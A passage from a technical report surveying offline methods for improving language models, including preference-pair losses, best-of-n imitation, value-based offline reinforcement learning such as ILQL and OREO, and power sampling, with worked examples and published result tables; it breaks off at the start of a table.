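*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) compared several such datasets for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics. Training on the best of 16 responses, on all 16, or on responses resampled by score raised the model's best-of-n accuracy in every case, but less than reinforcement learning designed for best-of-n did. Training on all 16 responses involves no selection, so some of the improvement probably had another cause, such as more consistent formatting.

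### Learning from pairs

Filtering and weighting teach the model only what to imitate, but training on pairs of responses, such as the best and the worst of n, also teaches it what to avoid. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known loss for pairs, called DPO.

The derivation reuses the previous section's formula, which recovers a reward from a model's probabilities before and after training. For the tilted distribution t, the reward is β log( t(y)/p(y) ) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

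DPO assumes, as the usual reward-model loss does, that people prefer one response to another with probability σ(r(better) − r(worse)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels in the difference. Putting the trained model q in place of t gives the loss

−log σ( β log( q(better)/p(better) ) − β log( q(worse)/p(worse) ) )

β log(q/p) therefore acts as a reward model, and the q that best fits the preferences is the tilted distribution for the reward those preferences reflect. Training needs no separate reward model and no new samples.

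In the four-response example, C's reward is 0.7 higher than A's, so people who behave as assumed prefer C to A 67% of the time. At β = 0.25, the tilted distribution multiplies C's base probability by 4.12 and A's by 0.25. The logarithms of these factors differ by 2.8, and multiplying 2.8 by β gives back the reward difference of 0.7.

Each DPO update makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely. The update is largest when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. They also recommend using the model that generated the pairs as the reference model. If that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm, at controlling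 sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

DPO has two weaknesses when a scorer supplies the pairs. If the scorer always ranks response C above response A, the loss keeps falling as C becomes more probable relative to A, so β no longer determines where training should stop. The loss also depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so halving both leaves it unchanged, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair.

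### Imitating best-of-n

Fine-tuning a model q only on the winner of each best-of-n draw minimizes the average of −log q(y) over winners. This loss equals the winners' entropy plus the KL divergence from q to the best-of-n distribution, so it is smallest when q matches that distribution. In the BoNBoN paper, however, Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement over the base model with this method.

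They attribute this to inefficient use of data, since the method generates n responses and trains on only one. The signal in each selected response is also weak. Best-of-8 moves the distribution by at most 1.20 nats, while a 200-token response with 0.44 nats of entropy per token contains about 88 nats of random variation. Training on the response teaches the model to copy all of that variation, whether or not it helped the response score highest.

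Their remedy compares the winner with the lowest-scoring response. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n·u^(n−1), where u is again the share of base-model samples that score lower, so the logarithms of this factor for the best and worst responses differ by

(n − 1)(log u_best − log u_worst)

On average this equals (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), or 18.15 for n = 8. The paired loss is the squared distance from that number:

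[ log( q(best)/p(best) ) − log( q(worst)/p(worst) ) − 18.15 ]²

Unlike DPO's loss, this loss has a finite target, which depends on n. Its minimum is not exactly the best-of-n distribution, because the loss pushes every pair towards the same gap. For n = 2 without ties, the minimum is a tilt proportional to exp(2u), with a win rate of 65.7%, compared with 66.7% for best-of-n.

The paired loss can still lower the probabilities of both the winner and the loser, and Gui and colleagues found that the probability taken from them tended to go to very long responses. BoNBoN therefore adds the plain loss on winners to keep their probability high. It weights the plain loss by 0.005 and the paired loss by 0.995 so that they contribute about equally.

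The experiments used Pythia-2.8B on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, with up to eight responses per prompt. BoNBoN reached a win rate of about 85% on dialogue with little change in response length. DPO and a related method, IPO, nearly doubled the average length at settings with comparable win rates. For comparison, exact best-of-6 has a win rate of 85.7% at a KL divergence of 0.96 nats. BoNBoN also had a better balance of win rate and estimated KL divergence than the other trained models. The experiments used the same reward model to rank the training responses and score the results, so the win rates do not measure human preference.

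Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, reverse the direction of the KL divergence. Plain imitation penalises the model for giving too little probability to responses that best-of-n would return. The variational method penalises it for writing responses that best-of-n would rarely return. When ties are negligible, this amounts to maximising

(n − 1) × (average of log u under q) − KL(q ‖ p)

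This is the objective from the first section with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1), so an algorithm such as PPO can optimise it. Raising u from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) note in *BOND* that this rewards avoiding bad responses more than finding excellent ones.

The method estimates u by comparing each response with a set of base-model samples. Amini and colleagues found that 250 samples per prompt gave stable estimates. Using 32 samples per prompt was still competitive and took ten minutes on one GPU. The same samples can be reused for any n, though Sessa and colleagues warn that errors in u matter more as n grows.

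Amini and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews and counted how many of the best trade-offs with KL divergence each method produced. The table shows each method's share of those trade-offs among the fine-tuned models.

| Method | Win rate against KL | Average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

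Actual best-of-n did better than all of these methods. Plain fine-tuning on the best-scoring outputs moved the model too far from the base model for the reward it gained. On summaries with n = 100, the variational method beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and roughly equalled it at higher ones. BoNBoN did poorly here, which conflicts with the results in its own paper, so its advantage may depend on the task or the tuning.

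Sessa and colleagues' BOND method minimises a mixture of both KL divergences. On news summaries with n = 8, an equal mixture reduced both divergences. It also raised the reward rank of the responses almost as much as the variational direction alone, and more than plain imitation did.

### Repeating the cycle

The trained model can write the responses for another round of scoring and training. If each of eight responses is already the best of eight, the best of them is the best of 64. In general, M perfect rounds of best-of-n amount to best-of-n^M, so the target of three rounds with n = 8 is best-of-512. BOND uses this to reach large values of n while comparing only a few responses at a time. With exponential weights, M rounds at β have the same target as one round at β/M.

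Later rounds of filtering and training help because training is imperfect and because the improved model may solve prompts it never answered correctly before. Without these effects, later rounds with a right-or-wrong filter would change nothing, because the first would leave only correct responses to any prompt the model could solve. Chaudhry compared one round with three on the counting puzzles, and accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%. This 3.2-point gain is close to the 2.3 points by which scores varied between machines.

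Repeating the process also makes the responses less varied. Repeated best-of-n does this by design, since it concentrates on ever higher scores. Filtering preserves the proportions of correct solutions on average, but chance can remove the rarer ones. If one of two correct solutions makes up a quarter of the correct responses, a batch of four correct responses will miss it 32% of the time. Training on that batch makes the solution rarer, and filtering doesn't reverse the loss.

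Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that the entropy of the model's outputs fell quickly when they trained only on correct responses, and progress slowed after about 100 iterations. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), self-improvement on mathematics problems stopped helping after about four rounds, and diversity declined as measured by pass@k. *No Model Required* (2026) cites a study of repeated fine-tuning in which sentence structure lost variety fastest and creative tasks suffered most.

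Selecting outputs still matters in every round. *Escaping Collapse* (2025) found that repeated training on unfiltered outputs made a model worse. Training on filtered outputs worked better, and a method based on boosting, which focuses on the examples the model still gets wrong, worked best.

### Results on reasoning tasks

Xiong and colleagues trained two models on about 860,000 mathematics problems, drawing four new responses per prompt in each iteration. They compared filtered fine-tuning with several alternatives, including GRPO. GRPO is an online method that scores each response relative to the others for the same prompt and also trains on the incorrect ones. RAFT++ is filtered fine-tuning with a correction for responses that come from a slightly older version of the model and a limit on the size of each update. The table gives average accuracy over three benchmarks.

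| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| DPO, repeated | 48.8% | – |
| Filtered fine-tuning (RAFT) | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Filtered fine-tuning came close to the more complex methods here, but Chaudhry found that it fell much further behind GRPO when all the responses were sampled from the base model before training. On the mixed set of 100 counting puzzles, both methods had 19,200 responses to learn from. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 67.3% of test puzzles before training, 69.6% after filtered fine-tuning and 78.8% after GRPO. GRPO did better even though Chaudhry tuned filtered fine-tuning with a search over 27 training runs across three prompt sets and did no such search for GRPO. Most of GRPO's gain came on hard puzzles.

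These figures come from taking the model's most likely output at each step. With ordinary sampling, filtered fine-tuning on the mixed set raised accuracy from 42.5% to 54.4%. A control run that rewarded only the answer format reached 60.3%, so the gain may reflect better formatting. GRPO reached 77.1%. No method improved pass@64, which was already 98% for the base model.

The two studies differ in how often they refreshed the responses and in how many prompts they used, and either difference could explain why their results differ. In Chaudhry's mixed comparison, training on a fixed set took less compute than GRPO (7.0 GPU-hours against 27.1), although the search for good settings took another 22.1 GPU-hours.

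*PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* trained a much stronger starting model on a fixed set of responses. Its team first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 666,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1-0528, a larger reasoning model. The resulting model, V1, wrote eight answers to each of 6,068 difficult mathematics questions, and another language model checked them against reference answers. The team dropped questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, along with correct answers longer than 48,000 tokens, which left 14,512 correct answers and 15,703 wrong ones.

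The loss is −Σ R × g(y), where R is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and g is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, but less strongly as g falls.

| | V1 | V1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 85.7% | 90.9% |
| AIME 2025 accuracy | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| AIME 2024 average length (tokens) | 22,535 | 30,560 |
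| AIME 2025 average length (tokens) | 25,993 | 39,835 |

Each competition has only 30 problems, so the 2025 gain is less than half a problem. The answers also became 36% and 53% longer, and V1 might have improved with the same extra computation. The paper argues that offline training is more stable than online methods such as GRPO, but it reports no online run from V1. It acknowledges that the best answers in the fixed dataset limit what the model can learn, and that the method suits models that are already strong.

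### Good parts of different responses

Imitating whole responses makes poor use of partial successes. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently. On average, only one response in 1,024 gets all ten right, so a filter that keeps only fully correct responses will usually reject all of a set of eight. But there is a 96% chance that the eight responses together contain a correct version of every step.

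A graded score does not solve this. The best of the eight responses typically has about seven correct steps, and fine-tuning on it also trains the network to repeat the three mistakes. Because the network predicts one token at a time, it may still combine what it learned from different responses, but the loss does not specifically train it to do so.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* uses a language model to mark each step of an agent's run as worth learning or not, so training can use good steps from failed runs and skip bad ones. This depends on the model judging steps correctly. Value-based learning instead uses the scored outputs to estimate how much reward each step is likely to lead to.

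## Offline reinforcement learning with learned values

A model that follows good estimates of future reward can combine the beginning of one recorded response with the ending of another, even if no recorded response contains both.

### Joining partial successes

Suppose a model plays a text adventure that deducts one point per move, and the dataset holds two runs. Run A reaches the hall in 2 moves and the exit in 10 more, while run B takes 10 moves to reach the hall and 2 more to reach the exit. Both score −12, so filtering by score cannot separate them, and copying either run takes 12 moves. Following run A to the hall and then run B to the exit takes 4 moves.

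Single-step values, also called Monte Carlo values, are the average reward that followed each choice in the data. From the hall, they correctly prefer B's route (−2 against −10), but they rate the two starts equally, at −12. A Bellman backup works backwards from the end. It values the hall at −2, the best that any recorded run achieved from there, which makes A's start worth −4 and leaves B's at −12. The general rule is

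Q(s, a) = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) among the next actions a′)

The state s is everything the model has seen and written so far. An action a is a single token or, for an agent, sometimes a whole message. The immediate reward is r, and the next state is s′. The discount γ is usually slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. V(s) is the highest Q(s, a) of any action a available in state s. When the only reward comes at the end of a response, Q(s, z) is the prefix value of s followed by the token z, apart from the discount.

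The backup can join the two runs only because both pass through the hall. In plain text, the state is the whole text so far, so two responses share no later states once they diverge. A backup can still find the best ending that followed a shared opening, and the network may generalize what it learned to similar prefixes.

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with film reviews. To put numbers on its example, suppose that reviews opening "The movie was" always score 0.6, while those opening "The movie wasn't" score 1 in 20% of cases and 0 otherwise. If the model continues as the data did, "was" is the better choice, with an average score of 0.6 against 0.2. But a model that has learned which endings score well can do better than these averages. A backup through the best continuation in the data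 therefore gives "wasn't" a value of 1 and "was" a value of 0.6.

Unlike the maximum, the exact prefix value from the section on steering accounts for how rare the good ending is. After "wasn't", it is 0.615 at β = 0.25, barely above 0.6, and 0.84 at β = 0.1.

A backup should take the maximum over the model's own choices but average over anything the model does not control. Suppose a useful reply from the user is worth 1 and any other reply is worth 0. If a question gets a useful reply 20% of the time, asking it is worth 0.2. Taking the maximum over the user's replies would instead value the question at 1, which would teach the model to rely on lucky replies.

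### How implicit language Q-learning works

Snell and colleagues' method, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), keeps these two operations apart by learning Q and V separately. It uses three networks, all of which normally start from the same pretrained language model:

1. A language model fine-tuned on the whole dataset, good and bad responses alike. This is the base model for generation.
2. A value network with small added networks, called heads, that turn its internal state into predictions. Two Q heads each predict a value for every token in the vocabulary, and one V head predicts the value of the text so far.
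3. A slowly updated copy of the value network, which gives the V head a stable target. For each token it uses the lower of its two Q predictions, as a guard against overestimates.

For every token a in the data, the Q heads minimise

( r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) )²

Q is trained with a squared error, so it learns the average over the replies and events that followed the token. The V head uses an asymmetric version called the expectile loss. If d is Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss is τd² when d is positive and (1 − τ)d² when d is negative. With τ = 0.5, V also learns an average. With τ = 0.9, an estimate that is too low gives nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount, so V moves up towards the value of the best tokens. V approaches the maximum as τ approaches 1, and its training uses only tokens that appear in the data.

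In the film example, assume that the word after "wasn't" decides the score and that γ is 1. The value of "wasn't" is then

0.2τ / ( 0.2τ + 0.8(1 − τ) )

This exceeds 0.6 only when τ is above about 0.86. Snell and colleagues tried 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on most tasks and reported the best result, so a new user will probably need to tune τ too.

During generation, ILQL adds β(Q − V) to the base model's log-probability for each token and renormalises:

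q(z | s) ∝ p(z | s) × exp( β[Q(s, z) − V(s)] )

ILQL's β multiplies the values, so it corresponds to 1/β elsewhere in this report. V(s) is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels when the probabilities are renormalised and only Q affects the choice. The table gives the average reward in the film example if the base model uses both openings equally often. Without guidance the average is 0.40.

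| τ | Value of "wasn't" | Average reward, ILQL's β = 4 | Average reward, ILQL's β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (single-step) | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

With single-step values, stronger guidance lowers the reward, because it steers the model away from the opening that leads to the best reviews.

One more term deals with tokens that the data never contains after a given text. The base model still gives them a little probability, and nothing in the losses above has trained their Q values, which could be far too high. ILQL therefore adds

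−α log( exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, z) )

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the usual language-model loss with Q in place of the logits. It raises the Q value of the token in the data and lowers the rest. If α is too large, Q starts to reflect how common a token is instead of how much reward it brings. Snell and colleagues set α to 1 for dialogue, 0.25 for Reddit comments and 0.0001 for the word game Wordle, and found that the exact value mattered little. Removing the base model's least likely tokens before sampling also often worked.

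### What ILQL achieved in 2022

The experiments used GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, so they are now mostly of historical interest. In the main experiment, one model asked questions about an image it could not see, and another model answered. The questioner lost a point for each turn until the conversation identified the image well enough. Snell and colleagues then added a two-point penalty whenever the answerer said "yes" or "no", and a wider penalty that also covered uninformative replies such as "I can't tell". The dataset contained many questions of the kind these penalties discourage.

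| Method | Original reward | Yes/no penalty | Wider penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Single-step values | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Plain fine-tuning | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

Under the original reward, the data were already close to optimal, and the differences between methods were within the margins of error. Under the penalties, most of the improvement over fine-tuning came from using values at all. Backups added 0.34 points under the yes/no penalty and about one point under the wider penalty.

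The Reddit experiments trained models on 4 million comments. When the reward came from a toxicity filter, ILQL and single-step values both reached the perfect score of 0, compared with −0.74 for filtered fine-tuning and −3.51 for plain fine-tuning. When the reward came from real upvotes, with 10 for a comment whose votes were positive and 0 otherwise, ILQL scored 9.83, filtered fine-tuning 7.06 and single-step values 6.23. A classifier that predicts upvotes graded the outputs, so these scores don't measure how readers would have voted. The models trained for upvotes also averaged −5 on the toxicity scale, the score for a moderately toxic comment.

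Snell and colleagues tested backups more directly with Wordle. They built a dataset in which 9% of games came from a strong player, 45.5% came from a player who opened the same way but then kept repeating the first two guesses, and the rest came from a mediocre player. As in the film example, the best opening usually led to a bad result. ILQL tended to give higher values to the strong player's moves, while single-step values tended to be higher for the mediocre player's. ILQL's advantage was much smaller on games reconstructed from Twitter posts, where it scored −2.13, compared with −2.23 for single-step values and −2.38 for filtered fine-tuning.

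Training took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and generation needs two networks instead of one. Training a single model to imitate high-value tokens removes the second network, but in the yes/no task it lowered the score from −5.57 to −5.96 and made the score far more sensitive to the settings. Treating whole utterances as actions gave a score of −5.89 and took four times as long per dialogue, because the model had to write several candidates and choose among them.

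### Why unseen actions look too good

Taking the maximum over estimates favors those that are too high. Suppose 1,000 possible next tokens are all worth 0.5, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will then be about 0.82 on average. A backup passes this error on to the previous state, where another maximum can add to it. An online learner would try the overrated token, get a lower reward than expected and lower the estimate, but an offline learner can't try the token, so the error stays.

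ILQL avoids this during training because its V head learns only from tokens in the data. Snell and colleagues also tested a variant that took the maximum over the whole vocabulary while keeping the penalty on unseen tokens. It scored −7.32 on the yes/no task, and its results varied about four times as much with the settings.

Unseen tokens matter again during generation, because the Q heads assign a value to every candidate token. The penalty helps, and so does multiplying by the base model's probability, since a token that the base model almost never writes then needs a very large value to be chosen. Other methods stay close to the base model by using a KL penalty, or chi-squared regularisation, which a later section covers.

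The more cautious a method is about rare actions, the less it can gain from a rare success, and Snell and colleagues warn that ILQL may not work well on highly suboptimal data.

### Harder tests of the idea

*LMRL Gym* (2023), a benchmark of games and simulated conversations, compared ILQL to single-step values, filtered fine-tuning and the online algorithm PPO, all using GPT-2 models. The table gives scores on a scale where 50 is the average in the training data and 100 is the maximum.

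| Task | Filtered fine-tuning | Single-step values | ILQL | PPO (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position shown | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Maze, position hidden | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |
| Text navigation, location shown | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| Wordle | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Chess endgames | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty questions | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
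| Guessing a city | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Selling a car | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

Only 11% of the recorded maze runs reached the goal, yet ILQL solved the maze almost perfectly when it was given its position. Mazes are ideal for backups because different runs often pass through the same squares. In the three conversation tasks, simple averages did better. *LMRL Gym* suggests that backups are harder to scale to more complex language. Conversations also rarely return to exactly the same state, so backups have fewer chances to combine parts of different conversations.

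*Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) offers two further explanations. The Q heads learn to predict targets that change with the value network, which can make training unstable. The heads also start from random weights, so the value network discards what the pretrained model had learned about which tokens are likely. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, ILQL scored below plain fine-tuning on four of six kinds of task and above it on one.

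Q-SFT stores the values in the language model's own token probabilities. The loss gives each token in the data a weight equal to its target value, between 0 and 1, and spreads the remaining weight over the rest of the vocabulary. A token that appears 20% of the time and has a target value of 0.9 ends up with a probability of about 0.18. The backups divide this by 0.2 to recover the value. Training needs no new heads and is much like ordinary fine-tuning. In the ALFWorld tests, Q-SFT beat plain fine-tuning on all six kinds of task, though by only one point on the easiest.

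During generation, however, Q-SFT uses the undivided probability as its value. Hong and colleagues prove that this probability lies between the token's true value and that value multiplied by the token's frequency in the data, so it does not overestimate any non-negligible value. But a token that appears 1% of the time and always leads to success may get a value as low as 0.01.

### Values for reasoning

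Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, train a language model and a value network together with a method called OREO. It rests on the exact next-token rule from the section on steering. Taking logarithms of that rule gives

β log( t(z | s) / p(z | s) ) = V(sz) − V(s)

so in the tilted distribution, a token's probability rises exactly as far as the token raises the prefix value. Adding this up from any point to the end of a response with reward R gives

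V(s) = R − β × (the sum of log(t/p) over the remaining tokens)

OREO trains the value network and the language model q, which replaces t, so that the two sides of the equation match as closely as possible at every token of every recorded response. The losses contain no maximum, and the target for V uses the final reward instead of another value estimate. Because the equation has to hold for every continuation, a perfect solution gives the exact prefix value rather than the average. It would therefore favour "wasn't" in the film example at β = 0.1.

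The DPO loss uses the same equation, but only at the start of the response, so it does not identify which steps led to the reward. OREO also needs no pairs, only responses that a checker has marked right or wrong. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the two mathematics sets, and success rates for a 2-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms |
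|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 47.5% | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 74.9% | 50.3% | 79.3% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 74.4% | 49.2% | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| OREO | 77.3% | 52.5% | 80.7% | 79.1% |

Copying successful runs was nearly as good as OREO in familiar rooms but fell further behind in new ones. Wang and colleagues attribute OREO's advantage there to learning from failed runs as well as successful ones. A version of OREO that enforced the equation only at the start of each response did worse on mathematics, which supports scoring every step.

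The value network can also guide a search. In one GSM8K solution, its estimate dropped from 0.82 to 0.39 after an incorrect step. Beam search with seven candidates raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 17.9% relative to always taking the most likely token. Many of these experiments used only the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Search also requires extra computation on every request.

### Values for agents

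Work on agents continues to use the ILQL approach. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses ILQL and single-step values as its two offline methods. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the expectile loss to whole actions instead of tokens. Its system, STEP-HRL, replaces the agent's full history with the current subtask, the latest observation and a short summary of progress. This is meant to keep the input short, but it should also help backups, because different runs are more likely to pass through similar states.

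With Mistral-7B, STEP-HRL succeeded on 97.0% of new ALFWorld tasks, compared with 74.8% for an earlier offline method that also divides tasks into subtasks. On new tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, it scored 75.2 against 65.1. Imitating expert runs in the new format was enough to beat the earlier methods, and the value-based stage improved on that. Of the settings Zhen and colleagues tried, τ = 0.9 and a mixture of expert runs and the model's own attempts worked best. The method depends on good expert runs, which another language model had to divide into subtasks and summarise.

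### Offline training without a value network

Other recent offline methods learn from failures without estimating values. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the loss that PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 used, which raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones. Right and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem share many steps, so penalizing a wrong solution also makes the shared steps less likely. In the paper's runs, the probabilities of correct solutions fell along with those of wrong ones, and accuracy dropped sharply after about 14,000 updates.

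The original loss does reduce the penalty on a wrong answer as its probability falls, but by then the shared steps have already suffered. Future Policy Approximation (FPA) reduces the penalty earlier, by predicting where training is heading. It takes the change in each logit since training began and extends it:

predicted logit = current logit + λ × (current logit − original logit)

Suppose a token's probability has fallen from 0.8 to 0.7 and it has only one alternative. With λ = 1, the predicted probability is 0.58. FPA uses the predicted probabilities only to set the size of each update. The prediction was quite accurate in one test, where a model taken after 5,000 updates was 12.69 nats from the model at 20,000 updates, and extrapolating with λ = 2 reduced the distance to 0.67 nats.

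The table gives average accuracy over seven groups of mathematics problems.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8% | 43.6% | 29.6% |
| DPO | 47.9% | 45.6% | 29.7% |
| Original loss | 46.3% | 47.4% | 29.7% |
| FPA | 51.8% | 49.4% | 30.9% |

The gain was large for one model and small for the Llama model, which was already instruction-tuned. On code generation, FPA beat the original loss by 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 1.4 for Llama. Oh and colleagues also compared FPA with DAPO, an online method derived from GRPO, on the same two GPUs. FPA reached 73% on MATH500 in about three hours, including an hour to generate the data, while DAPO took about 17 hours.

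FPA does not assign credit to individual steps, and it cannot combine two partial successes as a value backup can. Its results suggest that much of the difficulty in offline training for reasoning comes from penalizing wrong answers too heavily. Fixing that is easier than learning accurate values.

### Why online training became more common

Value-based methods have not become mainstream. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, attributes this largely to the number of possible outputs, since no network can list a value for each. ILQL avoids this problem by valuing one token at a time, so the training difficulties that Hong and colleagues describe are probably more important. Online methods such as GRPO do not need a value network because they compare responses to the same prompt with one another, which is simple when a program can check the answers.

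Fresh responses also show where the model currently goes wrong. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises a comparison by Tang and colleagues of online and offline training on preferences. The offline models were better at telling which of two responses people preferred, but the online models wrote better responses. Neither larger models nor a different loss closed the gap. A model trained on a fixed set of pairs can learn to rank those pairs correctly and still write responses that none of them covers.

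The usual correction for old data is importance sampling, which weights each response by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. These weights can become extreme for long responses. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the response gets a weight of about 21,000. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* cites evidence that the correction is often ineffective or unnecessary for language models.

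The comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues in the first section suggested that training doesn't have to be strictly online to get most of the benefit. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method that reuses older responses equalled or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code with fewer samples. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places online preference training between the offline and fully online approaches, and notes that such training is still limited by what the model produces.

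Offline learning still has a clear advantage where new attempts are expensive or risky, as in conversations with customers. A team with records of past attempts can start with filtered fine-tuning and single-step values, which take little compute to train. Backups are more likely to be worth the extra work if the records contain many attempts at similar situations and runs that started well often ended badly.

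## Concentrating on likely answers without a scorer

The methods so far need a separate scorer. Several others improve results by favouring responses to which the language model itself gives a high probability. They need only the token probabilities, not a reward model, tests or reference answers.

Concentrating on likely answers can work because a model may rank the correct answer first and still usually give a wrong one, as *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) points out. Suppose a prompt has one correct response with probability 0.3 and 14 wrong ones with probability 0.05 each. A single sample is wrong 70% of the time. Squaring every probability and renormalising raises the correct response's probability to 0.72, and taking fourth powers instead raises it to 0.99.

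### The power distribution

The power distribution does this to the probabilities of whole responses:

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

Here α is above 1 and the sum runs over every possible response. At α = 1 the formula gives the base model, and as α grows, the probability concentrates on the single most likely response.

This is the tilted distribution from the first section with log p(y) as the reward. The factor exp(r/β) is then p(y)^(1/β), and multiplying it by p(y) gives p(y)^(1 + 1/β). So α = 1 + 1/β, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* shows. The usual choice of α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3.

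Lowering the sampling temperature to 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it does so one token at a time and renormalises at every step. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the results differ. A model answering a simple sum starts with a plan 40% of the time and guesses 60% of the time. It is right 95% of the time after planning and 55% after guessing. The table shows the effect of α = 4.

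| Response | Base model | Temperature 1/4 | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, right answer | 0.380 | 0.165 | 0.548 |
| Plan, wrong answer | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Guess, right answer | 0.330 | 0.577 | 0.312 |
| Guess, wrong answer | 0.270 | 0.258 | 0.140 |
| Total for right answers | 0.710 | 0.742 | 0.860 |

Low temperature makes guessing, the more likely first step, even more likely, regardless of what follows it. The power distribution also multiplies each first step's weight by the sum of the fourth powers of its continuations' probabilities. That sum is 0.81 after planning and 0.13 after guessing, because the model's probability is concentrated on far fewer continuations after planning.

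Sharpening can favor a wrong answer when the right answer's probability is spread over many responses. If N equally likely responses have a total probability of m, their combined weight in the power distribution is m^α/N^(α−1), which for α > 1 falls as N grows with m fixed. Suppose ten differently worded solutions with probability 0.06 each reach the right answer, and one response with probability 0.4 is wrong. A majority vote over many samples from the base model picks the right answer. The power distribution with α = 4 gives that answer a probability of only 0.5%, so a vote over samples from it would almost always fail. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) studies this conflict between sharpening and voting.

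### Regenerate, then accept or reject

Nobody can compute the sum in the power distribution for a real model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, avoid it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics that needs only the ratio of two responses' probabilities. Their procedure, called power sampling, runs as follows:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampling from the base model at temperature 1/α.
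2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and regenerate everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Accept the new version with the probability given below. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1 until the response is complete.

The acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and

[ p(new)^α × q(old) ] / [ p(old)^α × q(new) ]

where q is the probability of writing the regenerated part of each version at the lower temperature. The q terms correct for versions that the low-temperature sampler proposes too often.

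In the planning example, suppose the current response is a guess and the sampler regenerates it from the start as a plan with the right answer. The ratio is 6.1, so the algorithm always accepts the new response. It accepts the reverse move only 16% of the time. Over many repetitions, the planned right answer comes up 55% of the time, which matches the table.

The guarantee holds only after enough repetitions, and long texts can require an enormous number of them. Working block by block is meant to give each round a good starting point. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling multiplies the number of generated tokens by about 8.8 for their average answer of 679 tokens. The multiplier grows in proportion to length, so with the same settings it would be about 91 for a 7,000-token answer.

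### Results against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling with versions of the same models trained by GRPO on mathematics problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming tasks, and GPQA is the set of science questions from the section on best-of-n. The table gives accuracy for single responses.

| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
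|---|---|---|---|---|
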